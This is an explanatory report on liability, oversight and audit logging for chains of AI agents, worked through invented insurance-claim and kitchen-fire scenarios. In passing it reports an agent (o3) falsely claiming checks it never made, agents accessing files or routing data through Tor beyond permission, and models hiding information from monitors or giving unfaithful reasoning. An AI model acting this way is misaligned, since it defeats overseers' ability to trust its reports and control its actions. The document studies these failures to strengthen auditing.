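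The cap rule is easy to check by hand, but thirty people with one yes-or-no decision each can produce more than a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov show that there is almost certainly no efficient way to check for gaps or diffusion in every case.

Requiring a guarantee also works badly for AI agents. If checking catches 95% of wrong payments, a manager can't guarantee that it would catch a particular one, so under the strict test she isn't responsible for failing to check. Braham and van Hees's weaker test is whether she could have made the harm less likely, which is a more sensible standard for people who supervise unreliable software.

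### The claimed impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that, for some systems of people and AI agents, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals is legitimate. They divide the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: a participant can have a share only if its actions affect the outcome.
- Foreseeability Bound: a participant's share can't exceed the probability with which it could have foreseen the outcome.
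- Non-Vacuity: at least one participant has a share above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops, in which people and AI agents react to one another. Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by the proportion of its beliefs that is independent of the supervisor's. Let a be the lowest score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee some outcomes with a probability above 1 − a. If the loop has N members, their shares of responsibility can't add up to more than N(1 − a), and Completeness fails if that is below 1. In a loop of three, this happens when a is above two-thirds. If a is 0.7, for example, the shares add up to at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility with nobody.

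By this account, the insurer can avoid the problem through how it designs the system. Its agents work in a chain, and the claims manager sees the result only after they finish, so there is no loop. A loop would appear if the assessment agent adapted to her corrections while deciding a claim. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest preventing agents from adapting like this within a single decision. Requiring her approval would also lower the agents' autonomy scores.

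A deployer could also reject the Foreseeability Bound, with good reason. Suppose a human clerk works alone and pays claims without opening the invoices, knowing that about 1 in 100 will be wrong. When she pays a wrong one, the axiom limits her responsibility to 1%, and Completeness requires somebody else to take the other 99%, but nobody else is involved. The axioms therefore conflict over an unlikely harm even without AI or a feedback loop, because they treat knowledge of a small risk as if it were slight knowledge.

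The proof also has a problem with likely outcomes. If 90% of claims end in payment, anyone who knows that can foresee payment with 90% confidence, however little they know about the agents. But when a is 0.7, the proof limits their confidence to 30%. The main proof leaves out how often the outcome ordinarily occurs, though a related calculation in the paper's appendix includes it.

Even if the proof could be repaired, the model would leave out the sceptics' main point. It deals with outcomes that, by definition, only members of the loop can affect. The head of operations who decided to create the loop isn't a member, so his share of the responsibility is zero. AI agents can have shares, and in a loop of one person and two agents with equal foresight, the paper's formula would give the agents two-thirds. A system could therefore satisfy all four axioms while the people involved answered for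 very little.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated systems. They acknowledge that this tests the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real deployments.

The paper is more useful on possible solutions. One is to make a named human overseer responsible, which satisfies Completeness but violates Attributability if the overseer had no effect on the outcome. That is roughly a moral crumple zone, and it suggests that a fair version would need the overseer to have an effect on the outcome.

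### Naming an owner before deployment

Thompson proposes designating overseers in advance. After a failure, some of the people who designed the system have left, and others knew about the fault but couldn't fix it. Investigators may also be reluctant to name anyone. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. An insurer investigating its own managers would probably feel some of the same reluctance.

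The owner should answer for the whole chain. If each of the four agents had a separate owner, three owners could truthfully say that their agents had followed instructions, and nobody would answer for the missing comparison with the customer's request. The owner would have to plan for misread invoices and limit the damage they cause, but wouldn't be to blame for every one.

It is fair to hold the owner accountable only if they can cap payments and stop the agents without asking permission. They also need access to the records, enough staff to review them, and the right to delay a launch or a change of model. Somebody senior may still overrule the owner, but should do so in writing, so that anyone who refuses a payment cap is accountable for the lack of one.

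Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these requirements can conflict. The claims manager knows how claims go wrong, but if her bonus depends on settling them quickly, she has a reason not to slow the agents down. The head of operations has the authority but may not know that the assessment agent never receives the invoice. Thompson thinks that adding oversight to an existing job isn't enough and that organisations need separate offices for it. A small insurer may not be able to afford one. It could make the claims manager the agents' owner if it gave her control of the cap and stopped tying her bonus to speed. It would also need a deputy to cover for her when she is away.

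Naming an owner doesn't release anyone else from responsibility. If the vendor knew that its model often misread this invoice layout and didn't tell the insurer, the vendor should answer for that, because the owner had no chance to plan for it.

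## Liability when several companies' agents are involved

When one company deploys one system, the law tends to treat the system's conduct as the company's own. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

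Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. A screenshot and some emails were enough to prove this, and nobody had to explain why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

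Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way.

California adopted a similar principle in AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the *Civil Code*. A defendant that developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that another person or company was partly at fault. If a customer sued the invented insurer, the insurer couldn't argue that its agents had acted on their own, but it could argue that the model vendor shared the blame.

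AB 316 doesn't by itself make anyone liable, and the customer would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong. Its practical effect may be small. *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, reports that no defendant was known to have used such a defence successfully. Business groups feared that the bill would keep out all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, and a late amendment clarified which defences and evidence are still allowed. A company can't argue that its agent caused the harm autonomously, but it can argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do, and a jury may find the two arguments hard to tell apart.

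### Three companies and one fire

Suppose the insurer, company X, also has an agent that arranges repairs. After the dishwasher leak, this agent searches a public directory and picks a booking agent from company Y, which nobody at the insurer has heard of. Y's agent sends workers to take up the wet floor, then calls an agent from company Z that can switch household power on and off remotely. Y's agent marks the kitchen "cleared", which at Y means the workers have removed the debris but at Z means the room is safe to power. Z's agent turns on the electricity, and the damp wiring catches fire, causing $30,000 of damage to the flat upstairs.

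The customer whose kitchen burned has an easier claim than the upstairs neighbour. If the insurer undertook to arrange her repairs, she can sue it for arranging them badly, whatever the agents told one another. The neighbour has no contract with anyone involved. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, examines how three legal doctrines would apply to a chain like this one, and the neighbour would have difficulty making a claim under each.

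Product liability law has a component-parts doctrine for goods that contain other companies' parts. In the usual American version, the maker of a part is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the maker was substantially involved in integrating it into a larger product and the integration made that product defective. The neighbour would struggle to prove either, because Y's and Z's agents each worked as designed and neither company helped to design the combination. He could instead sue X as the assembler, but a court would have to accept that three agents connected for a few minutes were a product, and that X assembled it even though X didn't choose the parts. Srinivasan objects that the doctrine assumes fixed components, whereas these agents chose one another during the job. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product.

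Under vicarious liability, or respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so strictly speaking it can't commit a wrong or hold a job. A court could avoid this problem for X's own agent by treating the agent as part of the company, much as the tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot. Srinivasan argues that the doctrine doesn't apply further along the chain because no principal authorised the specific actions. That is probably too strict, because employers can be liable even for acts they have forbidden, if the acts are closely enough connected with the job. The neighbour would find it harder to prove that Y's agent was working for X in the sense the doctrine requires. Y looks more like an independent contractor, and a company usually isn't liable for its contractor's negligence.

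Under joint liability, several companies whose negligence combined to cause one harm can each be liable for all of it. The neighbour can collect the whole $30,000 from whichever company has the money, and the companies can then argue over their shares. He has to show that each company he sues was negligent and that its negligence contributed to the fire. Srinivasan sees the missing record as the main obstacle, because without it the neighbour can't establish what Y's agent told Z's agent. But the neighbour might fail even with a perfect record, because both companies used "cleared" sensibly by their own conventions and a court may find neither negligent.

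His best claim is probably that the insurer was negligent to let its agent hire strangers for work that could start a fire. The insurer would answer that nobody could have foreseen a mix-up over one word. That answer is getting weaker, because Reid and colleagues warn that even a fixed field such as "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to the companies exchanging data.

Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the defence of blaming the AI. The wording covers any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, so all three probably lose it for their own agents. It is less clear whether X "used" Z's agent, which nobody at X knew about. More seriously, each company can still argue that the other two were at fault, and AB 316 has no rule for dividing the loss among them.

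### What the EU's new directive changes

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, would help the neighbour considerably because it makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence. It applies to products marketed or first put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain covered by a 1985 directive.

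The new text lists software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a legal news item, one of the directive's recitals, or explanatory notes, treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, also counts software-as-a-service as a product, which is relevant because Y's agent would run on Y's own computers. The insurer may be a manufacturer too, since the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company that only uses an agent it bought usually isn't liable under the directive.

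Suppose the fire happens in Lyon in 2028 and all three agents are new enough for the directive to apply. The neighbour still has to prove a defect, the damage, and a causal link between them, but he gets help with two of the three:

- **Disclosure.** Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to hand over relevant evidence at their disposal, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require them to present the evidence in a form he can understand.
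- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if a company doesn't disclose such evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **Presumed causation.** If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- **Technical complexity.** If the neighbour faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or causation, he needs to show only that it is likely, and the court then presumes it.

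The companies can rebut all these presumptions. The duty to disclose is also limited, because a company can't hand over a message that its agents never stored. The directive doesn't require companies to keep logs, though separate laws may. A company might therefore prefer to record very little, but the presumption for complex cases makes that risky.

The directive's definition of a defect suits connected agents quite well. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. Z's agent could therefore be defective because it switches on the power whenever an unfamiliar agent sends the word "cleared".

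It also treats components more broadly than the American doctrine does, because a component can be anything "inter-connected with" a product. The maker of the main product is liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the connection. Whether the insurer consented to Z's agent is debatable, because the insurer let its own agent pick any helper in a directory, and that helper then picked another. A court could treat that open permission as consent to every later choice, or it could decide that nobody can consent to a company they have never heard of.

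If more than one company is liable, the neighbour can recover full compensation from any of them, and the one that pays can then claim against the others. Contract terms can't limit his rights. If Z is based outside the EU, he can also sue its importer or authorised representative. His three years to bring a claim start only when he knows, or should know, which company to sue, which helps him if identifying that company takes a year. In its defence, Z could argue that the fault came from the design of the larger system and not from its component. Any of the companies could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude that argument.

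The directive's main limitation is the type of harm it covers. It applies to death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, but not to property or data that people use only for work. Only natural persons can be the victims, though an insurer that has compensated one can take over the claim. The invented insurer therefore couldn't use the directive to recover its $36,000, and Moffatt couldn't have used it to recover the airfare. For mistakes that cause only financial loss, which are probably the most common kind for office agents, claimants still depend on contracts and national negligence law.

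Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, a claimant there can't rely directly on the new rules against a company, because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. The directive mostly forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, so differences between countries should be fairly small.

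### Who can inspect, log or stop an agent

How much a claimant can prove depends on what the companies could see and record. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the rules the agents' operators share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept a shared framework, such as the rules of a marketplace. In the third, an open environment, agents interact with no common authority.

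| Power | One organisation | Shared framework | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | It can examine every agent | Each company can examine its own agents and take part in joint tests | Each company can examine only its own agents |
| Log | It can record the whole chain | Each company records its own part, and shared infrastructure can join the parts | Each company records its own side |
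| Stop | It can stop any agent | Each company can stop its own agents, and the framework can suspend a participant | A company can only stop its own agents or refuse to deal with others |

The insurer's original four agents belong in the first column, even though a vendor supplies the model, because Reid and colleagues treat a vendor that runs the model and the company that uses it as jointly deploying one agent. But a company can leave the first setting without noticing. If a customer uses her own AI assistant to submit a claim, the insurer's agents must deal with an agent that the insurer can't inspect or stop.

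In a shared framework, companies can no longer reverse an action alone. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is already relying on the deal, the buyer cannot cancel it alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The framework could have prevented this by requiring both agents to confirm the terms before committing, or by adding a cooling-off period before the deal took effect.

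The fire belongs in the third column. X could have stopped its own agent, but it had no way to stop Z's and didn't know Z was involved. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies in open environments to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile. Companies can also narrow what their own agents can do, but this makes those agents less useful.

### Proving whose agent it was

The neighbour has to sue a company, not "booking-agent-7", and he may need to prove what that company had authorised. A verifiable identity uses a cryptographic signature to tie an agent to the person or organisation behind it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. A delegation credential is a signed statement of what the agent may do, for whom and until when.

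In the fire, the insurer's agent might have carried a credential to arrange floor repairs at one address for up to $5,000. Y's agent could have given Z's agent no more authority than it had received. Z's agent would then have looked for permission to restore the power, found none, and stopped. Checking again at each important action also catches changes such as the buyer's corrected limit. But if the credential had permitted "restoring power once the room is cleared", it wouldn't have stopped Z's agent, which would have concluded that the condition was met.

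When agents belong to different companies, it is hard to decide whose signature to trust. Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials let a company prove claims about its agents without a central registry. Reid and colleagues report that the standards for both are mature, but that no widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents. They compare this with encrypted websites, where the free service Let's Encrypt became a nearly universal issuer of certificates. Commercial platforms can vouch for agents that run on them, but an agent on a home computer has no obvious issuer.

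Withdrawing a credential is also hard, because no central provider is in contact with everyone who might check it. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which works poorly for agents that run for months.

According to Srinivasan, the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 with agent identity as a priority, and a group at the World Wide Web Consortium is working on how agents identify and find one another. Two protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent, already define how agents communicate with tools and with one another. Standards work is further ahead in payments. Reid and colleagues describe a Mastercard service, launched in Australia in January 2026, that lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. Card networks can do this because all participants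 have already accepted their rules, so this is an example of the second setting.

Identifying each agent's operator also prevents one operator from posing as many. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. If the insurer's agent had picked Y because hundreds of other agents recommended it, those recommendations might all have come from Y.

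Srinivasan wants an agent's identity to lead to its developer, while Reid and colleagues want it to lead to the agent's principal. The neighbour may need both, because the developer matters for a claim about a defective product, the deployer matters for a claim about careless use, and they are often different companies.

### Who should pay

Srinivasan's main proposal is mandatory traceability. At every handoff, companies would have to record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. The neighbour could then prove that Y's agent sent "cleared" and that Z's agent switched on the power in response. The drawback is that three companies would store details of a customer's home and of one another's systems for every job, including those that go well. A national rule also can't bind a company outside the regulator's jurisdiction. And the record would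 establish the sequence of events but not who should pay for a misunderstanding caused by two different but reasonable conventions.

Strict liability for the deployer deals with that last problem, because the neighbour would no longer have to show that anyone was careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes something similar for criminal law, with strict liability for users when a risk is common knowledge and some strict liability offences for developers. It concerns agents that hire people who unwittingly help to commit crimes. Civil liability seems better suited to accidents like the fire, because a conviction wouldn't necessarily compensate the neighbour.

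But X, Y and Z each deployed an agent, so a rule that "the deployer" pays doesn't identify which of them should pay. Making only X liable can weaken the other companies' reasons to be careful. Suppose one repair in 1,000 ends in a $30,000 fire, an average cost of $30 per repair. Y could prevent these fires by spending $2 per repair to check what Z's agent understood, while X would have to spend $20 per repair to have a person telephone the customer. If X pays for every fire and can't recover anything from Y, Y has no reason to spend the $2, so X has good reason to spend the $20 instead. X needs a right to recover its losses from Y, and it needs the records to use that right.

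Srinivasan suggests, as one option for legislators, a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility. The neighbour would then have somebody to sue, and the developer could shift the loss to others by proving their fault. The presumption would probably work better against the agent's deployer, here the insurer, because it decided that its agent could hire strangers and the developer may have had no say in that. A small deployer might not be able to pay for a large fire, so the rule would also have to require insurance, which would make some uses of agents too expensive.

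The cheapest option is for the companies to agree in advance who pays. They can set out liability, dispute procedures and the meaning of words such as "cleared" in a shared framework that every participant accepts. This works well for losses among the companies, like the insurer's $36,000, if the insurer has enough bargaining power to get more from its vendor than a refund of fees. The agreement can't take away the neighbour's rights, because he didn't sign it. It also requires the companies to have dealt with one another before the job. The insurer could let its agent hire only companies that have signed its terms, and require those companies to do the same with their own helpers. It would then lose much of the flexibility of run-time selection, but it would know whom to pursue for the $30,000.

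## What a log must record and how it can be trusted

The neighbour whose flat burned needs the message in which one agent told another that the kitchen was "cleared", and the insurer needs to find the step at which $4,000 became $40,000. Ordinary agent logs may not be enough for either of them. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that programmers built these logs for debugging, and that the logs don't establish who wrote an entry, the order of the entries, or whether any are missing. The insurer has to decide what each entry should contain, and then how to convince an outsider that nobody has changed it.

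### One entry for the $40,000 payment

The payment agent's transfer could produce an entry like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | Payment agent, copy 17, started at 14:02 | Which of several identical agents acted? |
| Principal | The insurer; named owner, head of operations | On whose behalf did it act? |
| Delegation chain | Head of operations, claims system, assessment agent, payment agent | How did the authority to pay reach this agent? |
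| Input and source | $40,000 from the claim record; intake agent, copy 4, entered it from the invoice | What did the agent rely on, and where did that come from? |
| Tool call | Pay $40,000 to the customer's account | What did the agent do? |
| Permission check | Allowed, because the amount is below the $60,000 policy limit; rule version 12 | Why did the software let it pay? |
| Approval | None required | Did a person agree to the payment? |
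| Result | Bank accepted the transfer at 14:03 | Did the money leave? |
| Model and prompt version | Vendor's March model; instructions version 9 | Which software should the insurer test and repair? |

Reid and colleagues want identifiers that distinguish individual instances, not just types of agent. If the insurer runs twenty copies of the payment agent and one started with outdated instructions, investigators can't tell from an entry that names only "payment agent" which copy acted.

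If one agent serves several departments, the log must record the principal for each task. Reid and colleagues recommend putting agents in the same identity and access system as staff, each with its own permissions and a named owner, so that no agent uses a person's login. Without the delegation chain, the insurer would know that the assessment agent had asked for a payment but not whether it was authorized to.

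The payment entry shows only that the agent paid the amount in the claim record. The investigator can follow the source field to the intake agent's entry, which shows a $4,000 invoice as the input and $40,000 as the output. Without the input, the investigator would have to guess which agent introduced the error, and Chen and colleagues' experiments showed that such guesses are much worse when inputs are missing.

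If the log omitted the tool call, the insurer would have only the agent's message that it had paid the claim. If the log omitted the call's result, two attempts at one transfer might look like two payments. The version numbers matter because the vendor may have replaced the model since March. The new model might read the invoice correctly in a test, and the insurer could wrongly conclude that the old one had too.

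The record of the permission check helps investigators determine whether the rule was wrong or the software failed to enforce it. Here the software applied its rule correctly, but the rule allowed payments up to the policy limit. If the entry had shown a cap of $10,000 and the payment had still gone through, the fault would be in the software. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that companies should record the permissions in force at the moment of the action, since a written policy doesn't prove what the agent could actually do.

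If a payment needs no human approval, the log should explicitly say "none required", because a blank could also mean that somebody approved the payment and the software failed to record it. Even a recorded approval has limited value. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, notes that a record of a human override can't show whether the person exercised real judgement. Recording what the approver had on the screen, and for how long, would help a little. Three seconds on a forty-page file would suggest that the approver didn't read it properly, but a longer time is weak evidence of careful reading because the approver might have been on the phone for part of it.

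A list of events also has no entry for a check that never happened. To notice that a check is missing, the investigator needs a list of the checks each step required. Du and Chen reanalyzed the Who&When dataset of failed runs and found that in 58.7% of them, an agent with a coordinating or checking role stayed silent through the decisive error and was not blamed for it. In the insurer's case, the list of required checks would show that the designers had not required a comparison with the invoice at any step.

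Lack of space is unlikely to stop an insurer from storing every input. If each claim took up 2 megabytes, mostly for scans and photographs, 600 claims a day would need about 440 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. Agents that read thousands of web pages need more storage, but *Infosecurity Magazine* accepts that an agent summarising public documents needs less evidence than one that moves money. Solozobov describes three levels of record: lightweight, sampled and full. Sampling is useful for spotting trends but works badly for investigations. If the insurer kept a full record of one claim in ten, it would probably not have one for the claim that went wrong, so every payment should get a full record.

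### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash chain can expose the change if someone at the insurer edits the intake entry from $40,000 to $4,000 a week later to shift blame to the payment agent.

A hash function turns any text or file into a fixed-size number, called a hash, and even a tiny change to the input almost certainly produces a different number. In a hash chain, software calculates each log entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on the whole log up to that point.

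In a toy version with small numbers, each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the entry's amount in thousands of dollars, and dividing by 97. The chain starts from a hash of 0, so the first entry, for $40,000, has a hash of 40. The second entry, for $60,000, has a hash of 39, the remainder of (31 × 40 + 60) ÷ 97.

| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Amount after the edit | Recalculated hash |
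|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 40 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Policy limit | 60 | 39 | 60 | 87 |
| Payment | 40 | 85 | 40 | 21 |

The edit changes one amount but all three hashes. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 21 at the end, finds 85 in the log, and knows that something has changed. The toy function is easy to cheat because it has only 97 possible results, and an intake amount of 137 would give the same hashes as 40. SHA-256, a common hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has publicly reported two inputs that give the same result.

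But the forger may be able to rewrite the hashes too. If he replaces all three, the log ends in 21 and is consistent. The auditor can catch him only with a copy of the old final hash, 85, that the forger can't alter. The insurer could send its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. That would leave a forger at most an hour to rewrite an entry without being detected. It would also expose someone who deleted the end of the log, which could otherwise go unnoticed because the shorter chain is still valid.

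A hash only shows that the log has changed. To recover the original entry, the auditor also needs a copy of the entries, which contain customers' addresses, bank details and photographs of their homes. The privacy objection is strongest here, because a complete log puts this data in a second place where more people can read it.

The insurer can reduce the problem by leaving personal documents in the claims system and logging only a reference and a hash for each one. If the law later requires it to delete an invoice, it can do so without breaking the chain, but nobody can then check what the invoice said unless the customer or the repairer has a copy. The insurer also needs to add random characters to a short value such as a postcode before hashing it, or anyone could find the value by hashing every postcode. Reid and colleagues also describe systems in which agents handle only placeholders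 and a trusted program fills in the real data at the end. They suggest this to stop agents leaking one customer's data to another, but it would also keep the data out of much of the log.

### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain protects whatever entered it, including mistakes. The intake agent's $40,000 would have a valid hash, and so would an entry recording an approval that nobody gave. The chain also can't show that an event is missing if no software recorded it. Numbering the entries reveals a missing event only if that event had already received a number.

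Checking the log against records kept elsewhere can reveal both omissions and false entries. If the bank's list of transfers includes one with no matching log entry, the log has an omission. Comparing a logged amount with the invoice and the customer's claim form can show that the amount is false.

Agents shouldn't write their own logs. An agent that does can omit a step or report a check that it never made, as o3 did in AI Village when it reported hashes of files that weren't there. The harness, or a gateway in front of the payment system, can record every tool call whether or not the agent mentions it. Agents also shouldn't have permission to edit or delete these records. *Infosecurity Magazine* similarly argues that a separate policy layer should decide and record permission checks without relying on the model's reasoning.

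Even when the recorder runs outside the agents, the insurer still controls it. The insurer's managers may have as much reason as anyone to change an embarrassing entry, so the hourly hash should go to somebody they don't control.

### What an agent's written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the assessment agent wrote, "The amount is $40,000, the limit is $60,000 and the documents are complete, so I will approve." This apparent explanation is useful to an investigator because it suggests that the agent never considered whether $40,000 was the right amount.

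The agent's written reasoning doesn't prove why it approved the claim. Reid and colleagues call it well established that a model's written reasoning isn't necessarily faithful, meaning that it can describe a different strategy from the one the model acts on. Two other 2026 studies, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* and Zheng and colleagues' work on models' internal activity, also suggest this.

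Reid and colleagues still consider reasoning traces one of the best tools available. The trace is part of what the model uses to get from the question to the answer, and for some tasks a model can't succeed without writing certain steps down. A trace probably deserves more trust for a long calculation than for a short decision the agent could have made without writing anything.

An investigator can test an agent's reasoning trace in two ways. If the intake agent wrote that it had checked both pages of the invoice, the record of tool calls shows whether it opened the second page. If the assessment agent wrote that it approved a claim because the documents were complete, the insurer can rerun the claim several times with a document missing. If the agent still approves it every time, that probably wasn't the reason. When the vendor supplies only a summary of the reasoning, the log should label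 it as a summary.

Reid and colleagues warn that training agents on scores from a monitor that reads their messages may teach the agents to hide information in innocent-looking text, which would make the traces less reliable. They advise keeping these scores out of training. Having another program paraphrase the messages between agents removes many hidden signals, but not all. The insurer would also need to store both the original and the paraphrased messages, because paraphrasing can introduce mistakes.

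### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, which have certain listed uses or are used in products that safety law already regulates. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

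Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. That roughly covers the input and approval fields of the insurer's entry, but not the delegation chain or the permission check. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy the article when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. Article 12 doesn't yet apply, so no court has had to decide whether such logs are enough.

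Both the provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26) must keep logs. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, explains that each must keep the logs that are under its control. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the deployer must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

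Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. According to *Infosecurity Magazine*, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the agency didn't hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have left the agency about three months to investigate. The neighbour with the burned flat has at least three years to sue under the revised Product Liability Directive.

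*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore run an old claims system for years without the required logs. The invented insurer probably wouldn't need the exemption, because the Act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, not paying household claims.

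Two general standards for AI logs are in development. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes common requirements and an information model for recording events. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it was at the final-draft stage in June 2026. Its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027.

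There is less official guidance specifically for agents. Reid and colleagues report that AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, already requires logging the full chain of actions and handoffs. Du and Chen cite a 2026 Internet-Draft for an agent audit trail, but anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it has no official standing.

### Whether anyone can use the log

A company can meet a retention rule with a log that nobody can read. Solozobov distinguishes evidence that a company followed a process from evidence that lets somebody reconstruct a decision and judge whether it was adequate. A folder of six months' files is enough to show that the company followed a process, but it may be useless for reconstructing or judging a decision.

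Practitioners' commentary suggests that companies often stop at the first. Before the postponement, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a list of gaps in smaller companies' preparations for the AI Act. The list includes proof of log retention and records of human oversight, for which teams tend to offer only an organisational chart. The list is a commentator's impression, so it can't show how common the gaps are.

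An insurer can test its logs with little effort. *Infosecurity Magazine* suggests choosing one agent and one important action from last week, and using only existing records to establish who the agent was, what it could do, why the software allowed the action and what influenced it. Reid and colleagues propose a more systematic version, in which reviewers reconstruct a sample of finished cases while the company measures their accuracy, the time they take and the handoffs they miss. Successful cases are useful for testing logs because reviewers who can't explain a $4,000 payment that went well are unlikely to be able to explain one that failed.

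A log prevents nothing if nobody opens it until a customer complains. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search, group and summarise the entries, as well as diagrams of how information flows between agents. But a summary could leave out the one wrong figure, so the insurer also needs automatic alerts, which can work quickly. When an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute began sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, monitoring caught it and staff contained the incident within an hour.

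### Audita: records designed for assigning blame

Du and Chen's system, Audita, combines a secure record with a method for deciding who contributed to a harm. Each message between agents includes its author, its content, the earlier messages it acts on, its intended effect, and the author's cryptographic signature. The payment agent's message would cite the assessment agent's approval and commit to moving $40,000. The citation records that the payment agent acted because of the approval, so an investigator doesn't have to infer the connection.

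A recorder collects the messages in batches. It hashes the messages in each batch in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one hash remains, called the Merkle root. It then chains each batch to the one before. Unlike a plain hash chain, this lets someone prove that a message belongs to a batch of a million by showing about 20 hashes, without revealing the other messages. The vendor, the insurer and the regulator would each hold the root.

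Audita classifies messages as certified, suspect or missing. After a failure, it discards commands that never took effect, such as a second transfer that the bank rejected. It grades the remaining causes with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility and reruns the events to check each one. It reports separately whether a participant had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted.

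If the insurer's intake agent had a duty to enter the total it read, and it consistently read a smudged $4,000 as $40,000, Audita would find that the agent was involved but breached nothing. Du and Chen prove that when agents can follow their rules and still make mistakes, no standard that relies only on the record can clear all such agents and also catch every wrong output that caused harm. To do both, the auditor would have to know the right answer, which here means reading the invoice correctly.

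The assessment agent would also avoid blame, because it had no duty to compare the amount with the invoice. The result depends heavily on who writes the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the duties, findings of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. The verdict would not mention the designers who forgot the comparison unless the list gave them a duty to perform while the claim was in progress.

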